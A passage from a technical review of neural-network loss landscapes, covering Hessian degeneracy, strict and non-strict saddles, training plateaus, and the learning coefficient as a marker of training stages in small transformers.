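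Real problems are rarely exactly symmetric, so Arjevani compares them with nearby problems that are. For the 16-parameter network that separates two Gaussian clouds, the six nonzero eigenvalues form three equal pairs. Adding the two output biases leaves one equal pair and four single eigenvalues, and the kernel grows from 10 to 12 dimensions. For k clouds with random centres, the symmetric reference has perpendicular centres and an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times. Moving the centres to their actual positions splits this eigenvalue into k − 1 separate large ones. This would explain why experiments find more large eigenvalues when there are more classes.

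The composite symmetry argument also applies to the Hessian averaged over random starting weights. For two clouds and hidden layers of width h, this averaged Hessian has an eigenvalue of order 1/h that occurs at least (h − 1)² times. Arjevani uses this to show that almost all of a wide network's Hessian eigenvalues are near zero before training begins.

### Comparing the two accounts

Kühn and Rosenow, like Arjevani, explain small eigenvalues by starting from a simpler network with exact zero eigenvalues and tracking how those eigenvalues change. Both accounts attribute only a small part of a ReLU network's near-zero eigenvalues to its exact rescaling symmetries. The two explanations coincide in the example with a positive W₂. The second layer's ReLUs have no effect there, so replacing W₂ by MW₂ and multiplying the output weights by M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every matrix M close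 enough to the identity. This is the mixing symmetry of a linear network, and it is exact near this point. If W₂ is invertible, this symmetry gives d² of the d² + 2d zero eigenvalues. Rescaling the first layer's units gives another d, and trading the second layer's biases against the output bias gives the last d.

The two approaches differ mainly in which simpler network they use. Kühn and Rosenow remove the ReLUs and keep the weights. Their comparison therefore works for random weights and does not require symmetric data, but it does not explain why eigenvalues would repeat. Arjevani keeps the ReLUs and simplifies the architecture or the data. This approach predicts which eigenvalues are equal and how large they are, but it requires a known minimum and data close to a symmetric distribution.

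The CIFAR-10 experiment tests the linear comparison on all the weights of a trained network, while Arjevani's test on handwritten digits from MNIST covers only the last two layers. In the MNIST test, the hidden features of the trained network develop an approximate symmetry between the ten classes. When lengths in weight space are measured in a way that respects this symmetry, the eigenvalues lie in narrow bands. With ordinary lengths, the bands turn into separate clusters.

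## Saddles and plateaus that can stall training

Training can also slow down far from any minimum. The gradient is small near a saddle, so gradient descent takes short steps and the loss stays almost constant, forming a plateau. The length of the plateau depends on how close training comes to the saddle and on whether the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue.

### Escaping a strict saddle

Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle. For a quadratic loss with step size η, each step multiplies the component of the weights' displacement from the saddle along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is negative, this factor is above 1 and the component grows. Only starts with no component along the directions of negative curvature converge to the saddle, and these starts form a subspace of zero volume. For other losses,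 the starts that converge to the saddle lie on curved surfaces with as many dimensions as the Hessian has nonnegative eigenvalues, so their volume is also zero.

The proof treats one saddle at a time, which is enough when saddles are isolated, but in neural networks they usually form connected families. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to such families, and to losses whose gradient changes at a bounded rate inside the region where training stays, even if not elsewhere.

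Neither theorem limits the number of steps gradient descent takes to escape a saddle. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the loss near the saddle is x₁² − x₂² and the step size is 1/4. Each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. Gradient descent needs 12 steps to reach x₂ = 1 from x₂ = 0.01, and 35 steps from x₂ = 10⁻⁶. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/x₂ at the start, so a random start near one strict saddle rarely causes a long delay.

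However, earlier training can bring the weights extremely close to the line from which gradient descent can't escape the saddle. In another example by Du and colleagues, a long slope leads to the same saddle, and x₂ halves at every step down the slope. After 100 such steps, gradient descent needs about 171 more to bring x₂ back to its original size.

The main theorem of Du and colleagues uses a function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d strict saddles in turn. While it escapes one saddle, it moves closer to the later ones, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor, and the total time is exponential in d. If that factor were 1.71, as in the slope example, the eleventh escape would take more than 200 times as long as the first. Adding a small random vector to the weights when the gradient is small makes the number of steps grow only polynomially with d.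 Du and colleagues built this function for the proof, and it is not the loss of a network, but it shows that having only strict saddles does not guarantee fast training.

### Saddles without negative curvature

The guarantee fails altogether if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Take f(y) = y³/3, whose first and second derivatives are zero at y = 0. Gradient flow follows dy/dτ = −y², so a start at y₀ > 0 gives

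y(τ) = y₀ / (1 + y₀τ).

Gradient flow on x³/3 converges to the saddle at 0 from every start above 0, although the function is lower everywhere to the left. If the start is uniformly random between −1 and 1, training ends at the saddle half of the time. The function x²/2 + y³/3 has a Hessian of rank 1 at the origin, and gradient flow still converges there from half of the plane.

The products of two and three weights show how the Hessian affects the escape time. Set the target to 1 and start all weights at the same small positive value s₀. Gradient flow keeps them equal, and their common value s follows

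- ds/dτ = s(1 − s²) for the product ab
- ds/dτ = s²(1 − s³) for the product abc

Near the origin, the weights of the first network, ab, grow exponentially because the Hessian there has the eigenvalue −1. In the second network, abc, the Hessian at the origin is zero, and the weights' relative growth rate is proportional to their shared value s. Starting from s₀ = 0.01, ab reaches half the target at time ln(100) ≈ 4.6, while abc takes until about 99. With L ≥ 3 weights, the time to reach half the target is roughly 1/((L − 2)s₀^(L−2)).

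| Starting value of every weight | Two weights | Three weights | Four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

Dividing the starting value by ten adds 2.3 units of time for two weights, but multiplies the time by about 10 for three weights and by 100 for four.

If the three weights start at the same negative value, s rises towards 0 and never passes it, so training converges to the saddle, where the loss is 1/2. Such starting points are exceptional here, unlike in the example y³/3. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² and b² − c² constant, so it can reach the origin only if all three weights have the same absolute value.

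Training can also converge to a saddle when the weights don't all start equal. The critical points with a loss of 1/2 form the three coordinate axes, and the Hessian at (a, 0, 0) has eigenvalues a, −a and 0. If b and c start equal and a starts negative with the largest absolute value, b and c shrink to 0 together and training converges to a point on the a-axis. These points are strict saddles when a is not zero, so if all three weights start negative, training escapes unless the two with the smallest absolute values are exactly equal.

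Escape can still be slow. If a starts at −0.01 and b and c at −0.0101, a reaches 0 first and becomes positive, and the product then grows towards the target. This takes about 2,100 units of time, compared with 99 for a positive start of the same size. If b and c start at −0.011 instead, it takes about 590.

### Which saddles of linear networks are strict

Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that every saddle of a linear network with one hidden layer is strict, and that deeper linear networks also have non-strict saddles. The proof assumes full-rank data and distinct eigenvalues. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) proves the one-hidden-layer result under weaker assumptions, which also allow more outputs than inputs.

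Achour and colleagues classify all the critical points. Suppose the inputs are whitened and the target matrix has distinct singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > …. At a critical point, the product of the layers keeps some of the target's singular directions exactly and omits the others. The loss is half the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values. With three outputs and wide enough hidden layers, there are eight possible selections, so the loss has eight critical values.

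If the network keeps the largest singular values, as many as its narrowest layer allows, the point is a global minimum. If it omits a singular value σᵢ but keeps a smaller one σⱼ, the point is a strict saddle. Turning the kept direction by an angle θ towards the omitted one changes the loss by

−½ sin²θ · (σᵢ² − σⱼ²),

which is negative for any small θ. Wendin and Altafini exhibit a change of the weights along which the second derivative has the matching negative sign.

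The remaining case is a network that keeps the r largest singular values but could represent more. To add a missing direction at second order, training has to change two layers at once. The new signal must pass through the inner group of layers, which lie between these two, and the outer group, which lie before and after them. Achour and colleagues prove that the saddle is strict if, for some pair of layers, both groups have rank above r. They compute the outer group's rank after joining its layers through the input-output covariance. If, for every pair, at least one group has rank r, the saddle is non-strict.

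With one hidden layer, all saddles are strict because there are no other layers to block the signal. In deeper networks, a saddle is non-strict if three weight matrices have rank r. The product abc has both kinds of saddle at r = 0. At the origin, all three weights are zero and the saddle is non-strict. At (a, 0, 0) with a ≠ 0, changing b and c together creates a signal that passes through a, so there is negative curvature and the saddle is strict. The size of this curvature is only |a|, so strict saddles close to the origin are barely easier to leave than the origin itself.

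Achour and colleagues expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer than strict ones, because a non-strict saddle requires an equality of ranks for every pair of layers. To measure how long training stays near each type, they trained five-layer linear networks on random data using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Each run started near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left the strict saddles quickly but often needed many epochs to leave the non-strict ones. Someone watching the loss during such a plateau could mistake it for convergence to a minimum.

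*Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost all starting points in a suitable bounded region, even if the step size varies during training, as long as the steps are small enough. Gradient descent then converges to a critical point where the network's matrix is the best fit among all matrices of the same rank. The theorem does not rule out convergence to non-strict saddles, so that rank may not be the highest possible.

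Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, prove without using Hessians that every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle from which a path of decreasing loss leads to a global minimum. They assume only that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others, so the target may have repeated or zero singular values. Their paths use two kinds of moves. One turns a kept direction towards an omitted direction with a larger singular value, as in the formula above. The other adds an omitted direction, increasing its strength from 0 to its full value.

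The result covers both strict and non-strict saddles, because a decreasing path may start with zero slope and zero curvature. For the same reason, it does not give the time needed to escape. Lejay and colleagues also ran gradient descent 50 times, for 2,000 steps each, on networks with one hidden layer of 200 units. No run reached a critical point other than a minimum. All saddles of such networks are strict, so the experiment does not test the harder case of non-strict saddles.

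Width and the size of the starting weights can keep training away from non-strict saddles. Achour and colleagues recount that gradient descent with a standard random start can take exponentially long in deep linear networks with one unit per layer. If the layers are wide enough, the same kind of start leads to a global minimum in polynomial time. Achour and colleagues deduce from the proof that gradient descent meets no non-strict saddle on the way.

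### Plateaus from splitting a neuron

Nonlinear networks have a further source of plateaus. At a critical point of a network with one hidden layer, several copies of a neuron can replace the original if they keep its input weights and divide its output weight in shares that add up to 1. The shares may be negative or greater than 1. For every choice of shares, the wider network computes the same function and the gradient is still zero, so these critical points form a line or a higher-dimensional flat set with the same loss.

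Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, determine which of these points are minima. Their criterion uses the inner Hessian of the neuron, which is the part of the residual Hessian that belongs to its input weights w:

S = v Σ_k e_k φ″(w·x_k) x_k x_kᵀ,

where e_k is the output minus the target for example k, and φ is the activation function, which must have continuous second derivatives.

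The calculation for two copies is short. Let their shares be λ and 1 − λ, and move their input weights by (1 − λ)u and −λu. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by

½ λ(1 − λ) uᵀSu

plus smaller terms. If both shares are positive, the sign of the change is the sign of uᵀSu. If one share is negative, the sign is reversed. The table gives the full result for any number of copies, starting from a local minimum of the narrow network with positive loss.

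| Inner Hessian S | Points on the plateau that are minima |
|---|---|
| only positive eigenvalues | those where every share is positive |
| only negative eigenvalues | those where one share is positive and all others are negative |
| eigenvalues of both signs | none |
| zero, because small changes of w do not affect the neuron's outputs | all |

All other points on these plateaus are saddles. If S is not zero but has some zero eigenvalues, Ding and colleagues prove that every point whose shares lie outside both sets in the table is a saddle. Splitting a neuron at a saddle of the narrow network produces only saddles.

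A small example has a plateau with both minima and saddles. A network with activation φ(z) = z² is trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 1 and −1. One neuron with input weights w = (1, 0) and output weight v = 1 outputs 1 and 0. The second output cannot become negative unless v does, so this point is a local minimum with a loss of 1/2. Splitting the neuron into two copies with the same w and output weights that sum to 1 leaves the loss unchanged. If both output weights are positive, small changes still cannot make the second output negative, and the point remains a minimum. If one is negative, changing that copy's second input weight from 0 to a small nonzero u makes the second output negative and lowers the loss, so the point is a saddle.

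At the boundary, where one copy has an output weight of 0, reducing the loss requires simultaneously making the output weight slightly negative and moving the input weight. The resulting decrease is third order, and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there. The points that separate the minima from the strict saddles are therefore non-strict saddles.

The wider network can fit both targets exactly, with one neuron of each sign, but nothing pushes gradient descent off the part of the plateau where both shares are positive. Noise in the training could move the weights along the plateau, without raising the loss, until one share turns negative and gradient descent can escape the bad minimum, but this is not guaranteed.

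These theorems don't cover ReLUs, and Ding and colleagues point to a separate classification for them. Bo Liu proved that a minimum in the interior of an activation region has the lowest loss in that region. When a neuron is split at such a minimum, the copies turn on for the same inputs as the original, so Liu's convexity argument carries over to the wider network. Every point on the plateau is therefore a local minimum, whatever the shares are. With ReLUs and a finite dataset, splitting a neuron can create a path to lower loss only if the minimum lies on a border between regions.

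### Adding neurons at a bad minimum

If the inputs follow a continuous distribution, some lie arbitrarily close to the border of every ReLU neuron, and splitting can help again. The teacher-student problem with k perpendicular targets of length 1 and output weights of 1 has bad minima for k ≥ 6. Safran and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, adding a single neuron turns a bad minimum into a saddle. They checked these conditions numerically at the minima that gradient descent found.

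To see where the negative curvature comes from, split a student neuron w into two halves and move them by b and −b, with b perpendicular to w. As in the case of smooth activations, only the residual part contributes. Its sign depends on the average error over inputs on the neuron's border, weighted by (b·x)². Averaged over all directions b, the curvature is negative whenever

Σ |w_j| sin θ_j < Σ |v_j| sin φ_j.

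The left sum runs over the other student neurons, the right sum runs over the targets, and the angles are between each vector and w.

The bad minimum for k = 6, with five neurons near their targets and the sixth reversed, satisfies this condition. Solving the critical-point equations for the remaining entries of the weight matrix gives 4.95 on the left side of the condition and 5.26 on the right for one of the five neurons, and 5.20 and 5.43 for the sixth. Splitting either neuron in half gives an average curvature of about −0.12, although the narrow network's Hessian has only positive eigenvalues at this minimum.

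If the new neuron starts with zero weights, some direction lowers the loss without any further condition. Let e(x) be the student's output minus the teacher's. At a critical point, changing the length of a student neuron does not change the loss to first order, so the average of e(x) times the student's output is zero. The average of e(x)², which is 2L, therefore equals minus the average of e(x) times the teacher's output. So for at least one of the k teacher neurons, the average of e(x) times that neuron's output is −2L/k or lower. Growing the new student neuron from zero in that teacher neuron's direction lowers the loss to first order. For k = 6, this is the teacher neuron that the sixth student neuron points away from, and the loss initially falls by about 0.03 per unit of length.

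These arguments concern the copies of narrow minima inside a wider network. The wider network can also have bad minima of its own. Arjevani and Field analyse the symmetric bad minima of this problem and prove that adding neurons can turn them into saddles, though less symmetric minima require more added neurons. In the experiments of Safran and Shamir, a student with slightly more neurons than the teacher ended at a bad minimum far less often. However, the extra neurons make the Hessian degenerate at the exact solutions, which slows convergence at the end of training.

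### Learning in steps

When a linear network starts from small weights, its loss often falls in steps. Wendin and Altafini describe how the network learns the target's singular values one at a time, from largest to smallest, with a plateau before each. On each plateau, the weights are near a saddle where the network represents only the directions it has already learned, which is why the process is called saddle-to-saddle training.

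Suppose the inputs are whitened, the layers start balanced and aligned with the target, and each singular value of each layer starts at s₀ = 0.01. The directions then evolve independently. With one hidden layer, a direction with target σ reaches half its final strength at time

ln(σ/s₀² − 1) / (2σ).

With two hidden layers, the time is about 1/(σs₀). For a target with singular values 3, 1 and 0.3, the loss starts at about 5.05 and falls as follows.

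| Singular value | Time with one hidden layer | Time with two hidden layers | Loss after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 33 | 0.545 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 329 | 0 |

The number of plateaus is at most the number of distinct nonzero singular values that the network can represent, because equal singular values are learned at the same time. The height of each plateau is half the sum of the squares of the singular values not yet learned. The theory therefore predicts the heights from the data alone, while the plateaus' lengths also depend on the network's depth and the size of its initial weights.

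Depth makes the steps much more distinct. For σ = 1, the strength grows from 10% to 90% of its final value in about 2 units of time in both networks. The gap between learning the first and second directions is only 2.9 units with one hidden layer, so the plateau is barely visible, but it is 66 units with two hidden layers. Achour and colleagues cite a similar finding for a simplified model, in which deeper networks learned in steps even from larger starting weights.

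A balanced start keeps the singular values of all layers nearly equal, so each layer has approximately rank r when the network has learned r directions. With three or more layers, this makes the nearby saddle non-strict, meaning that its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. With one hidden layer, the saddle is strict and the next direction grows exponentially. If training starts further from the origin, the network learns all singular values at once instead of in steps, and it learns them faster.

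Because weight decay of strength d raises every Hessian eigenvalue by d, it can turn a plateau into a permanent stop. At the origin of a linear network with two or more hidden layers, the Hessian was zero, so any positive d makes the origin a local minimum. For the product abc with target 1 and equal positive weights s, gradient flow becomes

ds/dτ = s(s − s⁴ − d).

If the weights start at 0.01 and d is above 0.01, they shrink to zero, even though a much better solution exists. For the product ab, the origin remains a strict saddle as long as d is below the target.

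Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, study this effect in linear networks of any depth. As the weight decay decreases, the best solution gains one singular direction at a time. With one hidden layer, each new direction grows continuously from zero, but in deeper networks it jumps to a nonzero size. For the product abc with target 1, the best value jumps from 0 to 1/2 when the weight decay d falls below about 0.40.

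Nonlinear networks can also learn in stages. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and normally distributed inputs in d dimensions, where the target depends on only a few directions of the input. The gradient is large at first, and the network learns some of these directions within a fixed number of steps. Other directions have no effect on the early gradients, and the weights stay almost perpendicular to them.

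Training can find these hard directions later if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues along them. Montanari and Wang prove that such eigenvalues appear only above a threshold number of samples per input dimension. For one neuron learning the square of the input's component along a single direction, they predict a threshold of about 6, which agrees with their simulations. The best known algorithms for this problem need only 0.5 samples per dimension.

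Just above the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is very close to zero, so escape is slow. A random start in d dimensions has a component of about 1/√d along the hard direction. If the eigenvalue were constant at −γ, this component would take about ln(d)/(2γ) time to become large. In a run with d = 5,000 and 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss fell early, but the test loss stayed near its initial value until the neuron had found the right direction. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. The simulations support the hypothesis that the Hessian's negative eigenvalues cause the later learning, but the proof covers only the Hessian during a fixed number of steps, as d goes to infinity.

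## Flatness that the rank does not measure

A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian means that the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic function in some direction. The growth may be cubic, as when a network has one ReLU neuron too many, or quartic, or the loss may be exactly flat. The rank does not distinguish these cases, so two minima of equal rank can have very different amounts of low-loss weight space around them. The learning coefficient, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2001, measures that amount. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to a single minimum.

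### How the low-loss volume shrinks

Take a minimum with loss L* and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is below L* + ε. If the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ K · ε^c · (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where K is a positive constant and m is a whole number of at least 1. The exponent c is the learning coefficient. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^c, so a smaller c means that more of the nearby weights keep a low loss.

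Simple functions show how c relates to the rank. For x² + y², the points below ε form a disc of area πε, so c = 1. For x² as a function of two weights, they form a strip of half-width √ε. For x²y², they are the points where |xy| < √ε. Within the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1, this allows every y if |x| is below √ε, and otherwise only those with |y| below √ε/|x|. The total area is √ε times a factor that grows logarithmically as ε shrinks.

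| Loss | Volume below ε | Learning coefficient | Rank at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | πε | 1 | 2 |
| x², in two weights | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| x²y² | 2√ε · (2 + log(1/ε)) | 1/2, with a logarithm | 0 |
| ∣x∣³ | 2ε^(1/3) | 1/3 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |

If the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions to c add up. A quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a quartic one 1/4 and a flat one nothing. Steepness does not affect c, so 100x² and x² both contribute 1/2. Lau and colleagues also prove that c stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

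For the two-weight loss with t = 1, the low-loss points near the valley form a strip, the rank is 1, and c = 1/2. At t = 0, the loss is a²b²/2 and the rank at the origin is 0, but c is still 1/2. The scaling of the low-loss area with ε changes only by a logarithmic factor. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the low-loss area in the square is about 7.6 times as large as for the loss a²/2.

### Equal ranks, different coefficients

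Consider one ReLU target with d normally distributed inputs. With one student neuron, the Hessian at the solution has rank d and c = d/2. A second student neuron leaves the rank at d, but the cubic growth along d − 1 of the new kernel directions raises the coefficient to

c = d/2 + (d − 1)/3.

For d = 10, the extra neuron raises c from 5 to 8 without changing the rank.

Linear networks show the opposite pattern, in which the rank changes a great deal and the coefficient barely moves. Lau and colleagues reproduce a formula by Aoyagi for the smallest learning coefficient among a linear network's exact solutions. Balanced solutions have this smallest value. For the network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, the formula gives:

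| Rank of the target | Rank of the Hessian at a balanced solution | Half that rank | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 42 | 21 | 30 |
| 1 | 22 | 11 | 29.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

For a rank-1 target, the effective parameter count is 22 by the Hessian's rank but 59 by twice the learning coefficient c. Narrowing the hidden layer to two units leaves the rank at 22 but lowers 2c to 24. The wider network's Hessian has 438 kernel directions, compared with 24 for the narrower one, and the loss grows quartically along many of the 438.

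### Why half the rank is a lower bound

In all these examples c is at least half the rank. Muta and Imaizumi prove this for every local minimum of an analytic expected loss. If the Hessian has rank r, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss near the minimum into

L* + |u|² + R(v),

where u has r entries, v has the remaining n − r, and R is never negative. Dropping R can only enlarge the set of low-loss points. What remains is a sum of r squares, whose coefficient is r/2, so c must be at least r/2.

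The bound holds whenever the second derivatives are continuous, even if the loss has no power series. Near the minimum, the loss is then strongly convex in the r curved directions for each fixed position along the kernel. At each such position, the points with loss below L* + ε lie in an r-dimensional ball whose radius is proportional to √ε, so the volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^(r/2). The bound therefore also applies to the expected loss of the ReLU teacher-student problem.

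The same coordinates give an upper bound on c for analytic losses. The second derivatives of R are zero at the minimum, and its cubic terms must also vanish because they would make R negative on one side of the minimum. R therefore grows at most quartically, and c is at most r/2 + (n − r)/4. For the network with 460 weights and a Hessian of rank 22, these bounds allow any value of c between 11 and 120.5.

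Muta and Imaizumi checked their inequality on two linear networks with known coefficients. The first has 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and a rank-1 target. At three exact solutions, the ranks are 14, 21 and 12, while twice the coefficient is 14, 21 and 14. The solution of rank 12 therefore has the same learning coefficient as the one of rank 14. The second network has two hidden layers and a target of zero. At the three solutions they chose, the ranks are 2, 3 and 5, exactly twice the coefficient. (The paper lists the first coefficient as 1/2, but its own formula gives 1.)

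They also bound a covering number, the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every loss function in a neighbourhood to within a tolerance τ. Around an exact solution w₀, for weights within distance δ and tolerances above Cδ², it is at most

(1 + 2A/(τ − Cδ²))^(2c),

where A and C are constants. The tolerance has a floor because movement along the kernel changes the loss on each example by an amount of order δ². A bound on the gap between training and expected loss follows, with a main term proportional to √(c/N) for N training examples. This links a small c to better generalization, but only for weights close to an exact solution, and the bound contains a term of order δ² that more data does not reduce. The proof also obtains the covering bound with the rank r as the exponent first, and then replaces r by the larger number 2c. For this purpose the rank gives the tighter result.

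### Does discarding information lower the rank?

A 2022 online post, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, proposes a cause of low Hessian rank in networks that fit their data. It considers a network with n weights and one output, trained on k examples with squared error. The weights that give the same outputs on all k examples usually form a surface of dimension at least n − k. The gradient of the output on each example is perpendicular to this surface, so the surface can have more than n − k dimensions only if the k gradients are linearly dependent. At an exact fit, the Hessian's rank equals the number of linearly independent gradients.

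The post then argues that discarding information makes these gradients more likely to be linearly dependent. If two inputs produce identical activations in some layer, their gradients agree in every later weight and can differ only in the earlier ones. Training should also reach higher-dimensional surfaces of solutions from more starting points, so it should favour networks that discard information early.

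The algebra is correct at an exact fit, but at a minimum with prediction errors, the residual part of the Hessian can change the rank. A commenter pointed this out, and the post's author agreed that the equality is certain only at an exact fit.

The step from lost information to low rank is weaker. Suppose q inputs share their activations at a layer, and p weights come before it. Their gradients span at most p + 1 dimensions, so they are guaranteed to be linearly dependent only if q is above p + 1. In large networks, p is usually far larger than q. In the linear network with 20 inputs and 3 outputs, a first weight matrix of rank 1 discards 19 of the 20 input directions. The Hessian has rank 22 if the second matrix also has rank 1, but it has its maximum rank of 60 if the second matrix has rank 3, because a small change to the first matrix would let the lost directions affect the output again.

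ReLUs strengthen the post's mechanism. If two inputs turn off every neuron in a hidden layer, the gradients with respect to all earlier weights are also zero, so the two inputs have identical gradients and together contribute at most one dimension.

A low rank doesn't require lost information, either. A ReLU layer with two-dimensional inputs and weights v, −v, u and −u, where u and v are perpendicular, preserves its input, because subtracting the activations within each pair gives v·x and u·x. Yet the Hessian of the teacher-student loss at this solution has rank 6 out of 8. The solution is also an isolated minimum, so a low rank does not guarantee a surface of solutions. The post acknowledges this gap in a footnote.

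The author's experiments did not support its prediction about training. In networks with about 20 weights trained on four examples, the dimension of the solution surface did not seem to predict which solution training found. In later tests on very small datasets, networks with more surplus weights were less likely to reach a solution with a rank below the maximum. Counting dimensions may not be enough because the exponent in the volume formula determines which solution has more volume only when ε is small. At the losses where training settles on a solution, the constant K and the number of separate solutions also matter.

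### Estimating the coefficient

Exact learning coefficients are known for few networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Around the trained weights w*, they draw weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−NβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where N is the number of training examples, β is 1/log N, and γ sets the strength of a pull towards w*. If the low-loss volume follows ε^c, the average excess loss of the samples is c/(Nβ). Multiplying the measured excess by Nβ therefore gives an estimate of c. To draw samples cheaply, the method takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step.

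The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's formula for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, but Lau and colleagues had to tune the sampler separately for each range of network sizes, and some runs diverged. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. No exact coefficient is known for ResNet18, so these results support only comparisons between similar runs.

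Unlike c itself, the estimate depends on how steep the loss is. For a quadratic loss and a well-behaved sampler, an eigenvalue h contributes

½ · h / (h + γ/(Nβ)),

which is close to 1/2 only when h is well above γ/(Nβ). The estimate can therefore fall below half the rank. In the tests that Muta and Imaizumi ran on GELU networks, an eigenvalue of 0.007 counts about half as much as a large one. Twice the estimate was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuation. They suggest using it to decide which tiny eigenvalues to treat as zero.

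The same tests on ReLU networks gave no clear support. They used a finite set of inputs, and at four of the five points in each network at least one neuron had zero input weights. The loss of a ReLU network generally has no Hessian at such points, so there may be no Hessian rank to compare with.

### Marking stages of training

The learning coefficient has an exact role in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it with data. After N examples, the probability of the region around a minimum is roughly proportional to exp(−(NL + c log N)). A minimum with a lower loss but a higher c therefore becomes more probable than its competitor only once there is enough data. If its loss is lower by 0.01 and its c is higher by 5, this happens at about 4,200 examples. Gradient descent does not follow this rule, but *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise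 Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the analogy to motivate looking for stages of training in the estimated coefficient.

Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One has about 3 million weights and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in ordinary text. The other has about 50,000 weights and performs regression, predicting the output of an unknown linear function at a new point from example pairs in its input. They estimated the coefficient at many points during training and placed stage boundaries where the smoothed curve levelled off. They then measured what had changed in each stage.

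| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language | 900–6,500 | uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | some attention heads start to look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | "induction heads" find an earlier copy of the current token, which helps predict what comes next |
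| Regression | 0–1,000 | predicts roughly zero, whatever the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | many weights in the last normalization layer shrink to zero, and predictions for unusually large inputs get worse |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | the shrinking spreads to earlier layers |

Hoogland and colleagues also found a final stage in each model with no significant change. The main stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, although in three of those runs the language model's last stage split in two. The estimate fell during the third stage of the language model and the last two listed stages of the regression model. Saddle-to-saddle learning in linear networks only adds complexity, so it does not explain these falls. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that part of the fall in the regression model occurs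 because the shrinking weights stop the output from responding to many other weights.

They also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the regression model's Hessian, which showed only one of the model's four stage boundaries. This is evidence against using these two statistics, which depend mostly on the steepest directions, to detect stage boundaries. They did not measure the rank, so the result does not test it.

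Later work has applied the estimator to individual model components and in other settings. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated it for individual attention heads in the same kind of language model and followed how the heads took on different roles. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tracks the estimate in a family of regression models that differ in their training tasks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, and compares differently trained models under one fixed loss function.

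### Doubts about the estimates

The learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler can then drift towards lower losses and return a negative estimate. A strong pull towards w* prevents this. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable curves that way but leave open why the method works when the network is far from a minimum.

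The strong pull also changes what the method measures. The settings for the regression model give the loss and the pull equal weight, so for a quadratic loss an eigenvalue of 1 contributes only half its full share. The estimate could therefore fall because the loss became less steep along some directions, even if it did not become degenerate along them. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that one must choose the size of the neighbourhood, and the result can depend on this choice. For example, the loss hx² + x⁴ has c = 1/2 for any positive h, but at loss levels well above h², the volume of the region below that level shrinks as it does for x⁴, with an exponent of 1/4.

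The sampler needs careful tuning too. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across its five experiments to keep the estimates stable. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the standard sampler can return plausible but wrong values without warning. A version that adapts the step size for each weight gave more consistent curves and failed visibly when its steps were too large. The stage boundaries also depend on the amount of smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the threshold for a plateau.

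Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the estimate coincide with changes in the network, but they leave establishing a causal link to future work. The evidence is also mostly retrospective, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models. After training, researchers have matched changes in the estimate to known events, but nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

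## Measuring rank and curvature in trained networks

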